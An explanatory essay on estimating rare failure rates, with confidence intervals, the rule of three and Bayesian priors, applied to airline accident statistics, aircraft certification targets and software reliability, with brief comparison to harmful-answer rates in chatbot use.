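# What failure rates can be measured from airline flights and from frontier AI use

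## Exposure, failure rates and statistical confidence

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operation, such as fatal accidents per million flights or harmful answers per million messages to a chatbot. Analysts estimate it by counting the failures, measuring the amount of operation in which they could have happened, and calculating how far chance alone could have shifted the result. The method is the same for aircraft, drugs, electronic parts and AI models, although their records differ greatly.

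The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 38.7 million airline flights in 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that its chatbot ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would take airlines about 65 years to operate as many flights as ChatGPT received messages in one day. The gap has probably widened since. In a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

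These volumes alone do not determine which failure rate is known more accurately. Fatal air accidents are hard to overlook, but nobody checks most chatbot answers for harm. Many messages also go to the same model, so one flaw in its training can affect all of them. Most of next year's messages will go to a different model, to which this year's rate may not apply. Even without these difficulties, the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of failures counted, so two known failures in a billion messages leave about the same relative uncertainty as two in a thousand.

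### Trials and exposure

A trial is one unit of operation that either fails or does not, such as a flight, a message or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps). Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, measured in units such as flights, flight hours or messages. The failure rate is the expected number of failures divided by the exposure, and it is hard to interpret without its unit and a definition of failure. An upper bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at a given confidence level, which is 95% here unless stated otherwise.

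In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) base their account of reliability on failure, time and environment. They suggest that for AI systems, the amount of use may be a better measure of time than the calendar. They propose counting the calls to an algorithm and the miles driven by a self-driving car.

### From a probability to a count

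Suppose that each of $n$ trials fails with the same probability $p$, and that no trial influences another. The number of failures $X$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Its mean is $np$. If $n$ is large and $p$ small, only the product of the two matters, and the Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = np$ gives almost exactly the same probabilities:

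$$P(X=k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The Poisson model also covers exposure that does not come in separate trials. For a machine that runs for $t$ hours at a rate of $r$ failures per hour, $\lambda = rt$.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give an example with round numbers. A model answers a million queries a day, and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. Here $\lambda = 1$, so the model produces one harmful answer a day on average. Their footnote treats this as the same thing as the probability of at least one harmful answer in a day, which it is not. The chance of a day with none is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. (The slip does no damage to their argument. At 2.5 billion queries a day the same rate would mean about 2,500 harmful answers, and a day without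 any would be practically impossible.)

A complete count of accidents still needs a margin of error when it is used to estimate the underlying risk. IATA counted the accidents among all flights in 2025, and the statisticians who publish US death rates also work from a complete register. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues treat the observed number as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced. Likewise, the eight fatal airline accidents of 2025 could have been five or twelve with the same underlying risk.

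### What a count of failures can pin down

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. After $D$ failures, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{D}$, regardless of the number of trials. This error is 10% for 100 failures and about 0.13% for the 565,469 cancer deaths in one of Kochanek and colleagues' examples. Up to the data for 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics withheld any crude death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a cutoff it described as somewhat arbitrary. The number of fatal airline accidents in a single year would have fallen below that cutoff.

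With so few failures, the usual recipe of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors breaks down, and its lower limit can even fall below zero. The standard remedy goes back to Garwood (1936), in *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution*. For an observed count $k$, the upper limit $U$ is the mean at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit $L$ is the mean at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. With one failure, $U$ solves $e^{-U}(1+U)=0.025$, which gives 5.57, and $L$ solves $1-e^{-L}=0.025$, which gives 0.025. For any count above zero, both limits come from quantiles of the chi-square distribution:

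$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.025}(2k),\qquad U=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)$$

The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, and $L$ is zero when $k$ is zero. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses Poisson probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. Splitting the 5% evenly between the two ends is a convention, and Zielinski (2021) showed how to find the shortest interval by splitting it unevenly.

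The limits below for one or more failures come from factors that the CDC, the US public health agency, publishes for counts from 1 to 99. The limits for zero failures come from McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*.

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Interval as a multiple of the observed count | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
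|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.12 to 3.61 | 30 |
| 8 | 3.45 to 15.76 | 0.43 to 1.97 | 4.6 |
| 31 | 21.06 to 44.00 | 0.68 to 1.42 | 2.1 |

Dividing both limits in a row by the exposure gives the range of plausible failure rates. Two failures in 1,000 agent runs give a rate between 0.24 and 7.22 per thousand runs, and two failures in a billion messages give the same range per billion messages. The messages have a far lower failure rate, but in both cases the highest plausible rate is 30 times the lowest. Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 2025, and IATA's average for 2021 to 2025 implies roughly 31 over the five years. The highest plausible fatal accident rate is therefore about twice the lowest with five years of data, and nearly five times the lowest with a single year.

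More exposure improves the estimate of a failure rate only by producing more failures. At a fixed failure rate, ten times as many trials produce about ten times as many failures, which reduces the relative error by a factor of about three. If the rate is one in a million, measuring it to within 10% requires a hundred failures, which takes about 100 million trials, and someone has to recognise every failure.

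### When nothing has failed

A record without failures still limits the rate. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ rises, a clean record becomes less and less likely, and the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and therefore

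$$p\approx\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With 30 trials, it gives an upper limit of 10%, against an exact value of 9.5%, and the agreement improves with more trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in the early years of keyhole surgery, provided they had more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can exclude a death rate above 3% at 95% confidence, which is a much weaker claim than "no mortality".

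The 3 in the rule differs from the 3.69 in the first row of the table because the rule applies the whole 5% to the upper end, while the two-sided interval applies half of it to each end. Both numbers are correct, but a reader comparing two published bounds needs to know which convention each uses.

A short record without failures does little to narrow the range of possible failure rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from an earlier medical paper. An established contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make tissue visible, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate for the old agent. With only 167 patients, doctors cannot tell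 whether the new agent is much safer or much more dangerous than the old one.

### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statistics gives a single estimate of the new agent's risk that lies between the observed frequency of zero, which is implausibly low, and the upper bound, which is deliberately pessimistic. It requires an additional input called a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of $p$ before the first trial. Updating the prior with the evidence gives the posterior.

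Beta distributions are convenient priors for trials that either fail or succeed. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior has mean $a/(a+b)$, and after $r$ failures in $n$ trials it becomes Beta($a+r$, $b+n-r$), so $a$ and $b$ act like counts of failures and successes from an imaginary earlier experiment. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ trials without a failure it becomes Beta(1, $n+1$), whose mean, $1/(n+2)$, is also the probability that the next trial fails. This is the zero-failure case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives that probability as $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

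For the 167 patients, the rule gives 1/169, or 0.59%. The 95% point of the same posterior, the value below which 95% of the belief lies, is about 3/168, almost the same as the rule of three gives.

The agreement is not very reassuring, because the flat prior gives a 50% probability that the new agent harms more than half of patients, which no radiologist would believe. Another prior often treated as neutral, Beta(0.5, 0.5), halves the estimate to 0.30% and lowers the 95% point to about 1.1%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative when the data contain no failures, and that the analyst should choose a prior that reflects what is actually known.

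They do so for the contrast agent. Their prior has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and allows a 5% chance that the new risk is more than five times as high. After the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022% and the 95% point is 0.11%, both far below what the flat prior gives. The advice to use real knowledge is sound, but a prior can easily contain more than its user intended. The beta distribution that fits those two judgements puts about two thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, which is a surprising belief about a drug whose predecessor harmed 15 patients in 10,000. Most of the sevenfold drop from 0.15% to 0.022% comes from the shape of this distribution.

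All these priors would give nearly the same estimate if there were 31 failures in a few thousand trials. With no failures, the choice of prior can change the estimate by a factor of 27, as it does here, and no statistical procedure removes this dependence. This matters for rare failures because their records contain few events or none.

### A bound is not a probability that the rate is low

The 95% in a 95% upper bound is how often the procedure would produce a bound above the true rate if it were repeated many times. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the particular bound calculated, though even official statisticians sometimes describe it that way. Kochanek and colleagues write of an older interval that "the chances are 95 in 100" that it contains the true death rate. Later in the same document they explain correctly that, over a large series of counts that the same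 circumstances could have produced, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. NASA (2023) also explains confidence intervals for the failure rates of electronic parts in terms of repeating the same experiment many times.

A 95% confidence bound on a failure rate can be very different from a 95% probability that the rate is below that bound. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 systems fail in 4% of trials, the other 20 never fail, and a laboratory tests each system 100 times. A system with a 4% failure rate has a 1.7% chance of recording no failures, so about 17 of the 980 will have a clean record, along with all 20 of the good systems. The rule of three gives each of these 37 systems an upper bound of 3%, which is wrong for 17 of them, nearly half. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because fewer than 5% of the bad systems had a clean record. But it would be badly mistaken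 to pick a system with a clean record and declare a 95% probability that its rate is below 3%, because good systems were rare to begin with. A confidence bound doesn't take into account the proportion of good systems, which a prior describes.

A bound is also a poor input to further calculations. One of the three statisticians, James Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The family needed to know the probability that she was ill, which depends on how often the test gives a false alarm. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Assuming a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness, so using this "cautious" figure gives a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. Using the mean of a posterior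 that drew on expert knowledge of the test gives about 5%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together compounds their pessimism, making the combined figure more extreme than the stated 5%. Drug regulation sometimes uses a bound in place of an estimate. When a side effect appears only after a drug has gone on sale, official guidance tells companies to assign its frequency by the rule of three, using the number of patients in the trials where nobody had it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the side effect can then be listed as more common than it really is.

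### Four assumptions behind every figure

Every interval and bound above depends on four assumptions: the trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, every failure is detected, and future use resembles past use. More trials do not make any of these assumptions true.

The rule of three assumes independent trials, because its derivation multiplies $(1-p)$ by itself $n$ times. If a thousand trials must all succeed or all fail together, the record amounts to a single trial, and the upper bound is 95% instead of 0.3%. Real records lie somewhere between these extremes, and the number of trials alone is not enough to determine where.

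Engineers can pool exposure across parts only if the failure rate is constant. In NASA's life-test example, 231 parts run for 1,000 hours each without a failure, which counts as 231,000 device-hours. The zero-failure formula for continuous exposure, $-\ln(0.05)$ divided by the total hours, then gives an upper bound of about 1.3 failures per 100,000 hours. If the parts wear out after 5,000 hours, adding more parts to the 1,000-hour test will not reveal it. In language models, the failure rate varies more across queries than over time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. A rate measured on a random sample of traffic is still a valid average over that traffic, but it may be far too low for one kind of query and far too high for the rest.

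Complete detection matters most when the count is zero, because a system that nobody watches also produces no recorded failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If observers catch a known share $d$ of failures, the rule of three becomes $3/(dn)$, so catching one failure in ten makes the bound ten times as high. Usually $d$ is unknown, which is a good reason for the guidance that drug companies should not calculate frequencies from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. Complaints from chatbot users have the same weakness.

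Using a past failure rate to predict future failures assumes that the new trials are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Laplace's rule and the rule of three both need this assumption. Hong and colleagues observe that an AI system is likely to make errors when its operating environment changes. They count the training data as part of that environment, so an object that was absent from the data lies outside the conditions for which the system was built, even if the street and the weather are the same. For chatbots, the environment is largely what people ask, which changes over time. In OpenAI's sample of new accounts, the number of distinct tasks that a user had tried doubled within six months. A record without failures on the earlier tasks is evidence about the later ones only to the extent that they are alike in whatever makes the model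 fail.

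## What tens of millions of flights a year can measure

The airline record shows how precisely a large number of flights can measure the rate of a rare failure. IATA puts the rate for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. That figure is based on about 31 accidents, which gives a 95% interval from one per 3.9 million to one per 8.2 million. The eight fatal accidents in 2025 alone give a rate of one per 4.8 million, with an interval from one per 2.5 million to one per 11 million.

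Accidents of all kinds are more frequent, so we can measure their rate more precisely. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.73. In 2024 it counted 54, or 1.42 per million. IATA described the change as an improvement, but a difference of three accidents is far smaller than chance typically produces from one year to the next.

### Separating a trend from chance

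IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives one fatal accident for 2023, seven for 2024 and eight for 2025. This looks like a sharp deterioration. The flights in those years numbered 36.1, 37.9 and 38.7 million, so if the risk had been constant, the 16 accidents would have split into about 5.1, 5.4 and 5.5. The chi-square statistic compares the observed counts $O$ with these expected counts $E$:

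$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=3.32+0.49+1.14\approx 4.95$$

Chance alone would produce counts at least this uneven about 8% of the time, which doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for evidence of a change. Most of the unevenness comes from 2023, an unusually good year. Comparing only 2023 with 2025 is unfair because it means choosing the two most different years after seeing the counts, so the resulting probability of 4% or 5% isn't good evidence of a change.

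How long would it take to confirm that the rate had halved? At the 2021–2025 rate and 2025 traffic, airlines have about 6.9 fatal accidents a year, and after a halving they would have about 3.5. Take two periods of equal length, one before the change and one after. With no change, each accident is equally likely to fall in either period. With a halving, only a third of the accidents fall in the later one. The problem is then the same as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads a third of the time, and the number of accidents needed is

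$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}}{\tfrac12-\tfrac13}\right)^2\approx 68$$

The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real. Airlines would need six to seven years on each side of the change to accumulate 68 accidents. If the old rate were known exactly, three to four years of new data would be enough. Detecting smaller improvements from fatal accidents is impractical. By the same formula, detecting a drop of one fifth would take about 50 years of data before the change and 50 years after.

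Comparisons over a decade or more can therefore detect changes that annual comparisons miss. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 (95% interval 21 to 44) and reports that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower than in the previous ten years. Its percentages imply about 63 fatal accidents in the earlier decade. These counts are large enough to show that the rate clearly fell, but the fall could be anywhere from about 38% to 74%.

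IATA compares the current five-year average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights with one per 3.5 million in 2012 to 2016. If airlines flew about as much in the earlier period, these rates correspond to roughly 31 and 49 accidents, and chance would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The two averages alone don't quite establish a real improvement, but the longer record makes one very likely.

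### Five counts of fatal accidents in 2025

These intervals account only for chance. The choice of what to count can make a larger difference, as the published totals for 2025 show. The table's three new sources are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is the United Nations agency for civil aviation; Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which draws on a public accident database; and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*.

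| Source | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Safety Foundation | 15 | 12 | Aircraft models certified for more than 14 passengers, including some with piston engines |
| IATA | 7 | 8 | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes, including cargo and charter flights |
| ICAO | 10 | 4 | Scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes |
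| Airbus | 4 | 3 | Commercial flights by jets that carry over 40 passengers and their cargo versions, once the accident has a classified cause |
| Boeing | – | 3 | Commercial jets over 27 tonnes, except those made in China or the former Soviet Union, once the accident has a classified cause |

The highest total is four times the lowest. Very little of this gap comes from missed accidents. Airbus, for example, describes four fatal accidents in 2025 and explains why it counts only three.

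Four of the eight fatal accidents IATA counted involved jets, and four involved turboprops, which have propellers driven by turbine engines. The jets were an Air India Boeing 787, a PSA Airlines regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington, a UPS freighter that crashed in Louisville and an ACT Airlines freighter that hit a ground vehicle in Hong Kong. The other fatal accidents on IATA's list, which by elimination were the turboprops, involved Angara Airlines in Russia, LANHSA in Honduras, Eagle Aviation and Trident Aviation.

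ICAO leaves out charter flights, and Boeing classes both freighters, UPS and ACT, as charter cargo. ICAO's announcement does not list its four accidents, but its total of 387 deaths equals the sum for Air India (260), PSA (67), Angara (48) and LANHSA (12), so these are probably the four. Boeing's three are PSA, UPS and ACT. Only the PSA collision in Washington appears to be in both counts, even though the totals are close.

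The sources also disagree about the direction of change. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight, while ICAO's fell from ten to four, which ICAO called the year's strongest safety improvement. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, ICAO's counts for two years would still differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. In 2024 ICAO counted more fatal accidents than IATA even though it excludes charter flights, and the published definitions do not explain why.

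Sorting accidents by type adds another source of disagreement. For 2025, IATA reported no accidents from loss of control in flight, which is normally a leading cause of death. Flight Safety Foundation counted six, five of them fatal. IATA put four of its eight fatal accidents, including Air India, into a category for events it lacks the information to classify, which probably explains much of the difference. With half of the fatal accidents unclassified, a count of zero for loss of control is weak evidence of safety.

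### The missing Air India crash

Air India Flight 171 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the deadliest airline accident of the year. AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026) confirms that ICAO's figures include the crash. Boeing excludes it because the international group that assigns accident categories still listed its cause as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing's summary went to press.

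The rule by which Boeing omits the worst crash of its own aircraft is an older convention. Airbus applies it too, though it has no commercial reason to protect the 787, which makes the omission less suspicious. Boeing explains that its accident categories are meant to rank the causes that the industry should work on, and an accident without a known cause does not help with that. The rule is still poor for estimating risk, because the passengers' deaths are part of that risk whether or not investigators can explain them.

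The exclusion can last for years. EgyptAir Flight 804 crashed in 2016 but entered Boeing's statistics only recently, after the group changed its category from "unknown" to fire. Recent years are therefore the most likely to be missing accidents, so the latest part of the trend looks slightly better than it will after revisions.

One missing accident matters more when the data is divided more finely. Adding the Air India accident would raise Boeing's ten-year count from 31 to 32, which hardly changes the rate. But it would raise the count for 2025 from three to four, and the 787's count of hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) from zero to one.

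### Regions

Boeing groups accidents into seven regions by the airline's home country. Dividing each region's accident count by its accident rate gives the approximate number of departures there. The intervals below are based on these estimates and cover 2016 to 2025.

| Region | Departures (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million | 95% interval | Hull losses per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
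| Asia and Pacific | 94 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0.19 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 89 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 72 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.26 |
| South America | 14 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Middle East | 13 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 2.7 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 2.1 | 1.48 |
| Western and Central Africa | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 7 | 11.63 |
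| World | 286 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.28 |

Western and Central Africa is the only region whose airlines had no fatal accident in ten years, but it has by far the highest rate of hull losses. Its airlines lost six jets in about half a million departures, 40 times the world rate. The absence of fatal accidents is compatible with a fatal accident rate anywhere from zero to 60 times the world average.

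Fatal accident rates alone don't clearly distinguish any region from the world as a whole, because the interval for each of the seven regions contains the world rate of 0.11. Hull losses are more frequent, and their rates in South America and both African regions exceed the world hull loss rate by more than chance would explain. Analysts often use common, less serious events to learn about rare, serious ones, but this works only if the two have similar causes. In Western and Central Africa, hull losses are a better guide to safety than fatal accidents.

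Annual regional figures are even less reliable. IATA reported that the accident rate in the Middle East and North Africa improved from 1.09 to 0.53 per million flights in 2025, a drop from two accidents to one. The rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025, based on four accidents in about 62,000 flights. If the region's five-year average of 24 per million were the true rate, airlines there would have no accidents in almost a quarter of years and four or more in about 6% of years.

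A single year of data can still be enough to compare larger groups of airlines. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 3.09 for other airlines. These rates are based on 21 and 30 accidents, which give intervals of about 0.4 to 1.1 and 2.1 to 4.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But IATA notes that airlines outside its safety audit, which all eligible members must pass, fly mainly small turboprops, and these have more accidents than jets. The difference therefore doesn't show that joining IATA makes an airline four times safer.

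### Aircraft types

Boeing also publishes hull losses and rates since 1959 for each type of jet. The older Airbus A320 family has had 32 hull losses, enough to place its rate within a factor of about two. Newer types have had so few hull losses that their ranking is close to arbitrary. The Airbus A350 has had one, and its rate of 0.46 per million departures implies about 2.2 million departures. The Boeing 737 MAX has had two, at a rate of 0.27. The intervals, 0.01 to 2.6 for the A350 and 0.03 to 1.0 for the 737 MAX, overlap too much to show which aircraft is more dangerous. The two 737 MAX crashes also had a common cause.

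Six types show no hull losses: the Boeing 717, 747-8 and 787, and the Airbus A220, A330neo and A380. The 787 is among them only because the data omit the Air India crash. The 747-8 has made fewer than a million departures, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its rate is above three hull losses per million, more than ten times the recent world rate of 0.28. A type needs about 11 million departures without a hull loss to establish, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below the current average. An aircraft built in small numbers for long flights may be retired before it makes that many.

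Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had no fatal hull losses until one crashed near Paris in 2000. Boeing pools it with a dozen other retired types and gives no separate number of flights, so this example assumes 100,000. The observed rate was zero before the crash and ten per million after it, about 20 times the average across the whole jet age. The interval changed far less, from between 0 and 37 per million to between 0.25 and 56. Its upper limit rose by only half, as it would for any number of flights when the count goes from zero failures to one. Even before the crash, the interval was too wide to show that Concorde was as safe as other jets, let alone safer.

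### Detection and similar flights

Airline data meet the assumption of complete detection better than they meet the others, at least for fatal accidents. A crash leaves wreckage and bodies, and insurers and investigators get involved. Understanding what happened takes longer. Flight Safety Foundation found that investigators had released final reports for about 58% of the airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for only 41% of the fatal ones. The missing reports make it harder to classify causes and learn lessons, but the accidents are still counted.

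Detection gets worse quickly as events become less serious. Flight Safety Foundation's database holds 289 cases of overheating lithium batteries on passenger aircraft from 2020 to 2024, and 245 of them (85%) happened in the United States. Other countries probably report a much smaller share of their cases, and the foundation says its data are likely incomplete. The total rose from 83 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, but these figures don't show how much of the rise comes from more fires and how much from better reporting.

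Flights also resemble one another in ways that matter for safety. Crews follow the same procedures, and nearly every flight has one take-off and one landing. Final approach and landing take up about 4% of the time on a typical 90-minute flight but account for 48% of the fatal accidents in Boeing's data. Cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounts for 10% of the accidents. An extra hour of cruising therefore adds little risk, so the number of flights is a better measure of exposure than the number of hours.

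Even so, the definition of a failure shifts over time. IATA counts damage to an aircraft as an accident if it exceeds one million dollars or 10% of the value set for the aircraft, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies, and the accident rate has improved by more than the figures show. IATA also revised its definition in 2023 to include accidents that kill only people outside the aircraft, revised it again in 2025, and recalculated earlier years to match. Airbus defines a fatal accident as one in which somebody is "fatally or seriously injured", but does not apply this literally. It treats a 2025 crash in Toronto as non-fatal, although Boeing records two serious injuries.

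### A rate that keeps falling

The assumption of a constant failure rate holds less well, since flying today does not carry the same risk as flying in the 1970s. In Airbus's data, the yearly fatal accident rate fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025. Single years are noisy, and Airbus itself relies on ten-year averages, but Boeing's comparison of decades also shows a decline.

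Pooling the whole record would therefore give a precise rate that is too high for today's flights. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, or 0.65 per million, with a margin of about 8% either way. This is six times the rate of the past decade. The past decade's record gives a much wider interval, but it covers aircraft and airlines that still exist.

A five-year average is a reasonable compromise. Its midpoint is two and a half years ago, and if the accident rate falls by 60% every ten years, it drops by about 20% in that time. IATA's figure of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights would then be somewhat higher than the current rate. The uncertainty from chance is larger, since the true average could be about 30% lower or 40% higher.

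Part of the decline comes from airlines replacing old aircraft. Airbus gives a ten-year average of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for the generation of jets introduced from 1980, which have electronic cockpit displays, and 0.04 for the generation introduced from 1988, in which computers can stop a pilot from exceeding safe limits. The newer generation made 59% of the flights in 2025. As that share grows, the average rate should fall even if neither generation becomes safer.

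The comparison is based on few accidents. The newer jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, their busiest year, so a rate of 0.04 over ten years means at most about nine fatal accidents. Leaving out accidents that killed only people on the ground lowers the rate to 0.02. The rate also excludes Air India, whose 787 belongs to this generation. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may also have better training and maintenance, and accident rates alone don't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the aircraft's design.

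## Failure probabilities too small to test by flying

The record of airline flights is long enough to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in several million flights. Before an aircraft carries passengers, certification has to address failures that should be far rarer.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It sorts failure conditions, meaning states of the aircraft caused by failures or errors, by severity. Each class has its own limit on the average probability per flight hour.

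| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

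The limits are approximate, and a calculated probability of three in a billion can still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition. Stated in words, the standard is that the condition should not be expected to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how a rate of one failure per billion hours fits that standard. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, a figure that implies about 100 million flight hours across the fleet.

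### Where the number came from

The one-in-a-billion target goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed these systems one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking the total against every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

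$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number. The agency says that the number is not a goal for the accident rate, and that it has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe.

Boeing's data for 2016 to 2025 can be used to check part of this reasoning. Five of the 31 fatal accidents are categorized mainly as engine, system or component failures. The Lion Air crash of a 737 MAX should count as a sixth, although, by elimination, Boeing must have listed it under loss of control. Six of 31 is 19%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 37%, so the British guess of a tenth was reasonable. If flights over the decade averaged 2.4 hours, as they did in 2025, the six accidents happened in about 680 million flight hours, or one per 110 million hours. The upper limit of the interval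 for that rate is a fifth of the rate the British allowed.

So the record is long enough to show that the fleet as a whole meets the allowance for all systems together. The allowance for each failure condition is a hundred times smaller, and the record is far too short to show whether it is met.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure condition occurs less than once per billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without the failure occurring, by the rule of three. Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight hours for all jets since 1959. Jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, and at that pace, flying 3 billion hours would take 38 years.

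Even this assumes that every jet in the world carries the same system. By the time a fleet of 1,000 aircraft had flown 100 million hours, the airlines would have retired it. If the failure never occurred in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

A Bayesian calculation does not shorten the wait by much. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts with no useful knowledge of it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

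$$P(T>t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Fewer hours are enough only if the tester has strong evidence from another source.

### Why software makes it worse

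Mechanical parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure across many copies. Software doesn't wear out or break, but every copy contains the same faults from the start, and these cause a failure when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Two papers from 1993 explain what this means for testing, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

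Butler and Finelli consider a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Programmers correct each fault as it appears, and they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed the first few faults. If the trend continued, removing 23 faults would be enough, but at ten inputs a second, the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

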